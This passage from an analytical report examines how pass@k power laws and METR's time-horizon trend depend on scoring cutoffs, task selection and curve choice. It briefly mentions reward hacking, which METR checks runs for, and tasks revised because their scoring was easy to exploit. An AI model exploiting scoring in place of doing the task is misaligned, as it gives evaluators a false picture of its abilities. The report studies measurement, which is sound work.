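If tasks' success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k, the chance of failing all k attempts, is exactly 1/(k + 1). For large k, this approaches a power law with exponent 1. If we remove every task with p below 0.01 and spread the rest evenly between 0.01 and 1, the average becomes 0.99^k/(k + 1).

| Attempts k | Success rates from 0 to 1 | Success rates from 0.01 to 1 | Local slope of the second curve |
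|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 49.5% | −0.51 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.2% | −1.01 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 2.4% | −1.27 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.36% | −2.0 |
| 300 | 0.33% | 0.016% | −4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.000004% | −11 |

The missing tasks make up only 1% of the benchmark, and the two curves are hard to tell apart for the first few dozen attempts. A straight line fitted on log-log axes to the second curve at k = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 has a slope of −1.05 and accounts for 97% of the variance. An analyst who stopped at 100 attempts could easily report a power law with exponent 1. Extending that line to 1,000 attempts would overestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 10,000.

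More data eventually show a different power law in the birth-death process, but here they show that the asymptotic curve is not a power law.

Every real benchmark has such an end because it contains a finite number of tasks. With 127 tasks arranged as in the mixture above (64 at p = 0.1, 32 at p = 0.01, and so on down to one at p = one in ten million), the power law would last until roughly ten million attempts. At that point only the hardest task remains unsolved, and the failure rate would then fall exponentially.

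Faulty tasks flatten this curve too. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never reached 100% on GSM8K because one problem had a wrong reference answer.

### Tasks with no recorded success

Researchers who sample n attempts per task cannot measure success rates far below 1/n, because a task that hard will probably yield no successes and look the same as an impossible one. This limit works like a hidden cutoff, but on the success rates of tasks rather than the scores of attempts. According to the theorem, the asymptotic exponent depends on the smallest success rates, which are the ones this limit hides.

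Pythia-160M had no success in 10,000 attempts on about 55 of the 128 problems. If the success rates on those problems continue the fitted power law, pass@k will reach about 87% at a million attempts. If all 55 have a success rate of one in 500,000, pass@k will reach about 94% by then and approach 100% exponentially. If the model can't solve any of them, pass@k will stay at 57%. The recorded attempts on those 55 problems can't rule out any of these possibilities.

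The usual way of calculating pass@k does not remove this limit. It takes n recorded attempts and finds the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one pass. With one pass in ten attempts, half of all groups of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Using the observed 10% pass rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 41%, but that estimate is biased. The group method only works up to k = n, so any larger k requires extrapolation.

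### Predicting pass@k from fewer attempts

The simplest forecast extends a straight line fitted to pass@k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proposes estimating the distribution of success rates instead. Its method counts how many tasks fall into each range of success rates, including those between zero and 1/n, and fits a curve from a chosen family to the counts. The shape of that curve near zero determines the exponent.

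On synthetic data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error by about a factor of ten, or equivalently, reached the same accuracy with two to four orders of magnitude less computation. The two methods gave similar exponents on the full set of real Pythia data, so the main advantage is needing fewer attempts.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025) explains why line-fitting predicts poorly. Estimates of pass@k at different k come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. A small sample can also miss a slowly falling term that dominates later, as in a chain whose steps improve at different rates. If the failure rate is 0.99·k^(−0.8) + 0.01·k^(−0.2), extending the line from the first 100 attempts to a million gives a failure rate 27 times too low. In the truncated example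 the extrapolated rate was far too high, so the early slope alone doesn't show which way the forecast will err.

Kazdan and colleagues also found that the earlier distribution-based method consistently underestimates pass@k at large k, because its way of grouping success rates gives too much weight to very hard tasks. Their replacement fits a beta distribution directly to the number of passes and attempts on each task, and gives further attempts to the tasks with the fewest passes. Using between one and 100 attempts per problem, they predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 and compared their predictions with 10,000 real attempts per problem. On MATH and Code Contests, a set of programming problems, their predictions were the closest to the measured values. Fitted lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

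This is good evidence for forecasts over one or two orders of magnitude in k. Beyond the detection limit, the method assumes a power law, because a beta distribution always behaves as one near zero. In the truncated example, 20 attempts per task would produce an almost uniform fit, which would predict a power law and miss where it ends. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the true distribution may not be beta, and that they cannot measure success rates below one in 10,000. AI companies would need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude larger.

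Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, estimate the exponent another way. They give every unsolved task one attempt per round and discard the tasks that are solved. The remaining tasks become harder on average, although none of them changes. If the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, the number of unsolved tasks divided by the number solved in the next round rises linearly with the number of rounds, with slope 1/b, where b is the exponent. On HumanEval, 15 rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave an exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01, matching the value from the pass@k curve. Two larger models solved almost everything within a few rounds, leaving too few tasks to estimate an exponent.

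### What the exponent describes

The power law does describe how a particular model performs on a particular set of tasks. The Pythia exponents nearly double from the smallest model to the largest, even though the problems are the same. The tasks matter too, since no Pythia model solved any Code Contests problem in 10,000 attempts, which left no curve to fit. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) proves that in a simple linear model, the exponent depends only on the hardest tasks once the model's systematic error has vanished. The Pythia results show no sign of such a limit.

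Benchmarks need not contain the concentration of hard tasks that a power law requires. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* suggests that this concentration appears because benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulties and because researchers are more likely to report curves that follow a power law. The paper finds the same link between difficulty and power laws in repeated attempts to bypass models' safeguards.

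The power law is misleading when applied to a single task. If the task's chance of success per attempt, p, is known to be 0.001, going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts cuts the chance of failure from 37% to 0.005%. A power law with exponent 0.30 would predict that the chance of failure only halves. But if all we know is that the task was drawn at random from the benchmark, the average curve gives the right probability, because it accounts for our uncertainty about p.

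The growth in solved tasks also depends on how attempts are divided among tasks. Meir and colleagues show that when the exponent b is below 1 and a model works on each task until it passes, the number solved grows as the total number of attempts to the power b. With b = 0.34, ten times as many attempts solve only 2.2 times as many tasks. If the model instead makes one attempt at each task in turn, the number solved grows in proportion to the attempts, as long as there are many tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, this second method reached the same pass rate with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

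A high pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. On MATH, pass@k for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4% as attempts increased from 100 to 10,000. When Brown and colleagues selected one answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A pass on MATH is also based only on the final answer, so some of the rare passes may be lucky guesses.

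A stricter cutoff could change the exponent. If an attempt must now get two independent parts right, each with the old probability p, the success rate becomes p². The exponent then halves, because the share of tasks with p² below x is the share with p below √x. For example, if the old success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the failure rate after 100 attempts would rise from 1% to 9%, and the exponent would fall from 1 to 0.5. In general, requiring r such parts divides the exponent by r. A cutoff that multiplied every small success rate by the same factor would shift the line without changing its slope.

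## Do per-task cutoffs shape the growth of METR's time horizons?

Pass@k gives every task in a benchmark the same weight, but METR's time horizon takes into account how long each task takes a skilled person. The horizon is the human time of tasks that a model has a 50% chance of passing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They scored every attempt as a pass or a fail, which required choosing a cutoff for some tasks.

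### From timed tasks to a doubling time

The original measurement used 170 tasks from three suites.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | What counts as a pass |
|:---|---:|:---|:---|
| SWAA, single steps such as choosing the right file | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | The right answer |
| HCAST, mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Success, or the target score given to human testers |
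| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning research tasks | 7 | 8 hours | The average score of human runs that lasted 7 to 9 hours |

Researchers time skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks. On SWAA and HCAST, a task's human time is the geometric mean duration of the successful attempts, and researchers estimate it when they have no usable timing. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to score as high as they could, so every task counts as eight hours long.

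An AI model then works through the same tasks on its own. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, gives six as the present number. METR marks each run as a pass or a fail and fits a curve to the pass rates:

probability of passing = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The steepness β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Similar tasks form families, and each task in a family of n tasks has weight 1/√n, which stops large families from dominating the fit.

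The last step fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against the model's release date. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. This trend is exponential rather than a power law, because only the vertical axis is logarithmic. A calendar date has no natural zero from which to take a logarithm. The false exponents of earlier sections therefore have no direct counterpart here, but cutoffs could still change the doubling time.

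### Where the cutoffs enter

Many of the tasks, including all of SWAA, are scored only 0 or 1, so METR has no partial scores for them. A model's probability of choosing the right file is still an underlying score, as on any multiple-choice test, but METR's data do not include it.

Other HCAST tasks give a score between 0 and 1, and METR sets a cutoff for each one by hand. The cutoff is the score that the human testers were trying to reach. In one eight-hour task, for example, the aim is a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

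An HCAST cutoff affects the measurement twice, because METR also uses it to decide which human attempts succeeded. If the target for the trading program were only a tenfold speed-up, AI models would pass more often, but people would also finish sooner, so the task would count as shorter. These two changes partly cancel. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, which is typical of METR's fits, the curve predicts a pass rate of 23% on eight-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. If the easier target halved an eight-hour task's human time and raised the model's pass rate from 23% to 36%, the task would still fall on the same curve and the horizon would stay at two hours.

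RE-Bench has no such compensation, because its tasks count as eight hours whatever the cutoff. The tasks are scored on measures such as the logarithm of a program's running time, a language model's loss on unseen text and the share of programming problems solved. A more lenient cutoff on any of these would raise the pass rate at eight hours and therefore the fitted horizon. The existing cutoffs may be somewhat strict, since the people who set the human average could use AI tools.

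A badly chosen cutoff does not necessarily distort the growth trend. If stricter cutoffs halved every model's horizon, the doubling time would stay the same. It changes only if the cutoffs shift older and newer models' horizons by different factors. That could easily happen here, because longer tasks more often have continuous scores, and only the newer models pass many of the long tasks.

### Horizons from continuous scores

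Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous scores instead of passes and fails. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about 56 minutes to nearly two hours. The growth in horizons also became steeper, although the researchers think the steeper slope is probably an overestimate.

One reason for caution is that the two horizons measure different things. With continuous scoring, the horizon is the human time at which a model's average score is 0.5. With pass/fail scoring, it is the human time at which the model reaches the human target in half of its attempts, which is usually harder. For example, a model that scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 in six runs of a task with a cutoff of 0.8 averages 0.5 but never passes.

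A small experiment in the same paper shows how loosely average score and pass rate are related. METR staff graded AI-written changes to one of their own code repositories, giving 0 for a change that needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 for one that needed minor corrections before they could accept it, 0.75 for one that was acceptable with small flaws, and 1 for one that was acceptable as it stood. On one issue, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.35 over five attempts. That average could come from one acceptable change or two, a pass rate of 20% or 40%.

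Partial credit also steepens the slope, because it raises the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. It helps most on long tasks, where continuous scores are more common. In METR's original estimates, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released just under two years later, had one of 56 minutes. This increase is 3.4 doublings, or one every 6.9 months. If partial credit left GPT-4's horizon unchanged and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to two hours, there would be 4.5 doublings, or one every 5.2 months. A change of scoring rule could therefore shorten the doubling time over this period by a quarter, even if the models did nothing differently.

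The effect is smaller over the whole period. Kwa and colleagues estimate a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025), which is 11.7 doublings. A twofold error in o3's horizon would account for only one of them, so scoring rules on the long tasks can't have produced most of this growth.

The test would not remove a hidden cutoff in tasks that return only 0 or 1, because it gives no partial credit on them. It also changes two things at once, the scoring and the meaning of the 50% point. A cleaner test would keep pass/fail scoring and move the cutoffs, for instance to 80% and 120% of the human score, but Kwa and colleagues do not list one among their robustness checks.

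### The influence of a few RE-Bench tasks

A cutoff effect would be easiest to see on RE-Bench, because it has a fixed human time, continuous scores and demanding cutoffs. Pass rates on RE-Bench rose much more abruptly than those on HCAST.

| Model | HCAST pass rate | RE-Bench pass rate |
|:---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 4% |
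| o4-mini | 61% | 27% |
| o3 | 65% | 40% |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which came out two months apart, the HCAST pass rate rose by 7 percentage points and the RE-Bench pass rate rose by 36, from 4% to 40%. Each RE-Bench rate comes from only 56 runs (eight runs of each of seven tasks), so 4% is about 2 passes and 40% is about 22. The apparent decline in the RE-Bench rate from 11% to 4% over the preceding models is a difference of about four passes.

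The continuous scores would show whether performance itself jumped, but Kwa and colleagues report each model's RE-Bench results only as pass rates. The bell-curve model from earlier in this report gives a rough idea of what those rates imply. If scores on a task are normally distributed, the average is 1.75 standard deviations below the cutoff at a pass rate of 4%, and 0.25 below at 40%. The average would have had to rise by 1.5 standard deviations, a substantial improvement. But an even larger earlier rise of 2.25 standard deviations, from 4 below the cutoff to 1.75 below, would have moved the pass rate only from 0% to 4%. The table could therefore make steady progress look like a late surge.

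Some indirect evidence suggests that o3 really was a large step forward. Its horizon was above the long-run trend, even when Kwa and colleagues used continuous scores. But that comparison combines all the suites, so it does not show what happened on RE-Bench.

In March 2026, METR checked how much its results depended on publicly available tasks, which AI developers might have included in training data. For most models, leaving these tasks out changed the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, it cut the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of this drop to the five RE-Bench tasks in its current suite, all of which are public.

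| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Train a small model to be a good chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get an older model to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR considers the high scores legitimate and notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems in general. It explains that a few tasks can have a large effect on a model's horizon.

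Five tasks out of 228 have this much influence because they are among the longest. Only 31 tasks in the current suite take people eight hours or more, so RE-Bench makes up about a sixth of the tasks near the top of the range, where the curve for Opus 4.6 crosses 50%. Each RE-Bench task also gets full weight because it is its own family, whereas a task in a family of 16 gets a quarter of that weight.

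The cutoffs may have amplified the change. Models often pass every run of a METR task or fail every run. METR reported that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It also reported that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a model's scores vary little from run to run, a modest improvement can move all of its runs past the cutoff. A rise in the pass rate from 0% to 100%, as on the chatbot task, could therefore reflect a small gain in score or a very large one.

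The effect on the trend is moderate. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 differ by 0.74 doublings, or about three months of progress at the rate METR has measured since 2023. The effect matters more when comparing models released close together. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 2.4. With the private-task figure for Opus 4.6, and assuming that Opus 4.5 stays near 5 hours, the factor is only about 1.4.

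### The 50% and 80% trends

Kwa and colleagues also calculated the human task time at which each model has an 80% chance of success. These 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizons. This similarity is weak evidence about the effect of cutoffs, because 80% is the chance of passing a task rather than the score needed to pass it, and both horizons are calculated from the same passes and fails.

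The two trends are not even separate measurements of those passes and fails. Setting the probability in the fitted curve to 80% gives

80% horizon = h/4^(1/β).

With β = 0.86, this is one fifth of h. If β were the same for every model, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two doubling times would agree exactly. They are close, at 207 and 204 days, so β had no strong trend over time. If lenient cutoffs on the long tasks doubled a recent model's h and left β unchanged, both of its horizons would double and the doubling times would still agree.

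METR cautions that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because the curve has only two adjustable parameters. Better results on hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon. Improvement on short tasks can also lower the 50% horizon. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon rose to more than two hours, almost double the original figure, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

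Outside researchers have tested other parts of the analysis. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models with more flexible curves, which predicted held-out results better. They do not dispute the exponential growth. Their data record only whether each run succeeded or failed, so a better curve can't recover the information the cutoffs removed.

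METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task timings. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) took them into account, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47% because the failures suggest that the tasks are harder than the successful times imply. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring about one effect of the HCAST targets, which determine which human attempts count as failures. But the analysis did not re-score any AI runs, and ErnestScribbler names a bias that could still change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the human times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks.

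### Time Horizon 1.1 and its ceiling

In early 2026, METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1. The new suite added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in some cases because the scoring had errors or was easy to exploit. The total rose from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
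|:---|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row are not independent, because both use the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The new suite gives faster growth since 2023 because it lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The choice of tasks therefore changed the recent doubling time by about a fifth, nearly as much as partial credit did in the comparison of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

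METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. This weakens the compensation between target scores and human times. A stricter target automatically lengthens the measured times of people who succeed, but it lengthens an estimate only if researchers correctly judge how much work the target adds.

By spring 2026, METR's task suite was nearly too easy to measure the leading models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so when a model passes most of the long ones, there is little data on where its success rate falls to 50%.

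Pass/fail scoring makes this ceiling lower than it needs to be. Once a model passes every run of a RE-Bench task, improving on that task no longer affects its horizon, even if its programs become twice as fast. The underlying scores could still distinguish it from its successors. But they would need some checking, because a high score does not always reflect good work. METR already searches the runs for reward hacking, where a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, and its reviewers can change the result of a run.

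*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. One such task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Judging each design as useful or not is another pass/fail cutoff, and a pass rate of zero can't show how close the designs came to being useful or whether newer models came closer.

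Ten days later, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study with a continuous outcome. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The task resembles one in RE-Bench, but the study compares running times and has no human score that participants must reach to pass. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure describes people working with AI, so it is not a time horizon. It also depends on the performance level at which METR compared the two groups, but the comparison can be repeated at other levels because the outcome is continuous.

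## Does the exponential come from converting pass rates into human time?

METR fits its curves to passes and fails but reports the results in hours and minutes. Some critics of the time horizon argue that this conversion produces the exponential by turning steady gains in score into doublings. When they plotted the plain share of METR's tasks that each model passes, it rose in a nearly straight line until about 2024 and in a steeper straight line after that.

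### From points to doublings

Suppose a suite has equally many tasks in every doubling of human time, from one second to 30 hours. Thirty hours is 108,000 seconds, or about 2^16.7, so the range contains 16.7 doublings and each holds 6% of the tasks. If a model passes every task shorter than its horizon h and fails every longer one, then with h in seconds

score = log₂(h)/16.7, and therefore h = 2^(16.7 × score).

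Each 6 points of score correspond to one doubling of the horizon, and each 20 points to roughly a tenfold increase.

| Share of tasks passed | Time horizon |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | 10 seconds |
| 40% | 1.7 minutes |
| 60% | 17 minutes |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 100% | 30 hours |

Real models don't switch from passing to failing at a single task length. But METR's fitted curve is symmetric around h on a logarithmic time axis, so failures on shorter tasks cancel out passes on longer ones. With the slope of 0.86 used earlier, a model with a one-hour horizon would score 70.1%, compared with 70.7% if it switched suddenly from passing to failing at one hour.

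The cancellation stops working near 30 hours, because the suite has no tasks longer than that for a strong model to pass. Near this limit, doubling the horizon from 8 to 16 hours takes only 4.2 percentage points, or about 10 of the 228 tasks, instead of the usual 14 tasks. Steady gains in score would then look like faster-than-exponential growth in the horizon.

METR's current suite comes close to this even spread. The 66 SWAA tasks, which take people 1 to 30 seconds, make up 29% of the suite and cover 29% of its doublings in task length. Tasks of eight hours or more make up 14% of the suite and cover 11% of the doublings. The critics found that each doubling of METR's published horizons corresponds to a gain of about 6 points in score, as the formula predicts, although the relationship bends slightly at a score of about 25%.

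They also point out that the horizons look odd if one reads minutes as units of ability. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. That one update added more minutes than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it added 1.3 doublings, or about 8% of the range.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

The same formula works in reverse. If horizons double at a steady rate, scores on an evenly spread suite rise in a straight line, so a straight line doesn't show that the score is the more basic quantity.

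The score and the horizon would follow different trends if the suite had an uneven spread of task lengths. If METR doubled the number of tasks above one hour and left the rest alone, each doubling of the horizon would add 4.6 points to the score below one hour and 9.3 points above it. A model family whose horizon doubled every seven months would then gain points faster after passing one hour. Its horizon would still follow the same exponential, because h is the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%, not a count of tasks. In this respect, the horizon depends less on the designers' choice of tasks than the score does.

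The critics also grant that the conversion rests on empirical findings that could have turned out otherwise. Human times on these tasks range over five orders of magnitude, and AI success falls as they rise. If AI failures were unrelated to human time, the fitted curve would be flat, with no meaningful 50% point. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found something close to this on video-understanding tasks, where human time and AI success were only weakly correlated.

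Even where the method works, its results apply to one kind of task. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

The critics are more persuasive when they question what human time measures. Research on human testing suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder. If so, the logarithm of human time is a reasonable measure of difficulty, and a steady doubling of horizons is steady progress towards harder tasks. Human time also depends on who does the task. METR's engineers were roughly ten times faster than outside professionals on tasks taken from METR's code.

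Both descriptions fit the same results, so the choice between them depends on the question. Someone who wants to know when AI could take over day-long programming tasks needs a time horizon in hours. But a doubled horizon is not evidence that a model is twice as capable in any wider sense.

### Is every tenfold increase equally difficult?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. To test this assumption, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between the logarithm of human time and AI difficulty with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates but never fall:

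log-odds of passing = ability of the AI − β·f(log₂ t).

The function f converts human time into difficulty and is the same for every AI. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty and related tasks tend to be similarly hard.

Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, f was nearly flat. Tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI, though some take people fifteen times as long as others. Outside this range, f was close to a straight line. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

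Suppose a tenfold increase in human time normally adds 1 unit of difficulty but adds only 0.2 units between 3 and 30 minutes. An AI developer whose models gain half a unit of ability per year would need about five months to get from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks and two years to get from there to 5-hour tasks, though both steps have the same height on METR's chart.

The evidence for the flat stretch is good. Nguyen and Fithian held back whole families of related tasks and predicted the results on them. Both of their models scored better on average than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The flat stretch could still be peculiar to the tasks METR chose.

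These results don't undermine the exponential growth. Neither Nguyen and Fithian nor METR uses release dates to estimate horizons, so the fitting doesn't force the logarithms of the horizons to follow a straight line over time.

Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model gives each AI a unitless ability score. After rescaling, these scores almost coincide with the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and match them visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's straight line ignores the flat stretch, so its published horizons behave like a measure of general ability on the whole suite, although they are labelled in minutes. On this reading, the critics are right that the exponential is a steady rise in ability on another scale. But the steady rise is still a finding, and it does not depend on assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty.

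### Other success curves

Making f more flexible is one way to change the conversion from success rates to human time. In March 2026, METR tried about ten others, including curves with thicker tails and simple rolling averages. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

The two horizons move in opposite directions because METR's standard curve is too sensitive to failures on easy tasks. The fitting method heavily penalises confident mistakes: the penalty for a failure is 6.9 if the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of passing, but only 0.7 if it predicted 50%. When a strong model fails a few tasks that take people seconds, a shallower slope reduces the total penalty, so the fitted curve flattens. This moves the 80% point towards shorter tasks and the 50% point towards longer ones, where few results constrain the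 curve. That is why Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell when METR counted its failures on short tasks as passes.

METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Curves with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that the differences in slope between models are mostly noise. With a shared slope, the 50% and 80% horizons must double at the same rate, so the similar rates that Kwa and colleagues found for the two horizons do not independently support the trend.

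Errors in the human times are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. When times are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. One correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. It works by adding more noise, measuring the effect and extrapolating backwards, so it is very uncertain. METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60% for leading models.

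Such changes affect a horizon's level much more than its long-run growth. A 35% reduction is 0.62 doublings, while three years of growth at METR's post-2023 rate of one doubling every 131 days is 8.4 doublings. If the reduction applied only to the newest model, the doubling time between the endpoints would lengthen to about 142 days. Over a single year at the post-2024 rate of one doubling every 89 days, the same reduction would lengthen the doubling time to about 105 days, so estimates of recent growth depend more on the choice of curve.

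METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Its confidence intervals, which account for the choice of tasks, often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with only one adjustable number per model. It assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h, it has a 25% chance at 2h and a 12.5% chance at 3h:

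probability of passing = 2^(−t/h).

The horizon h is then a half-life. Ord explains this by treating a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed, with human time in place of the number of steps.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. In the model, halving the chance of failure per minute doubles the horizon at every success level, so these horizons should double together.

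In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. A new analysis had fitted Weibull curves, which have an extra parameter, k, that lets this risk change. For every model k was below 1, typically around 0.6, which appeared to mean that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. The table compares the three curves for an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

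| Success level | Constant risk | METR's curve (slope 0.86) | Weibull curve (k = 0.6) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 33 hours | 129 hours | 74 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 31 seconds |

The curves have the same 50% horizon by construction, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17. Ord reports a larger gap between fitted curves, with a Weibull 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's. METR's curve fits slightly better overall, but the results don't show which curve is right at 99%. A 50% horizon is therefore of little use to anyone who needs very reliable agents.

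The choice of curve hardly affects the 50% horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* fits both a constant-risk curve and METR's type of curve to the same results. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the comparison, the constant-risk curve gave a half-life of 4.1 hours and METR's type gave a 50% horizon of 4.3 hours.

A good fit doesn't show how agents fail either. Suppose every task has a constant risk of failure, but some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Long risky tasks almost always fail, so most successes on long tasks come from the safer ones, and the average risk per minute appears to fall as tasks get longer. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of constant-risk tasks can exactly reproduce any of METR's curves with a slope of 1 or less.

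Repeated attempts can help distinguish the explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task of the same kind once. This still holds when averaging over tasks with different risks, provided the mix of risks is the same at every length. The curve for passing twice should therefore match the curve for passing once, shifted to tasks half as long. The shift would be larger if the risk fell during a task and smaller if it rose.

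For all five of the strongest models in METR's original data, Zhao found a smaller shift than a constant or falling risk would produce. In the newer data, this result disappears for the leading models when the analysis includes only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. A small shift could mean that errors build up during a task, or that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. Zhao's analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, but it doesn't support the idea that agents become less likely to fail as they go on.

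### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

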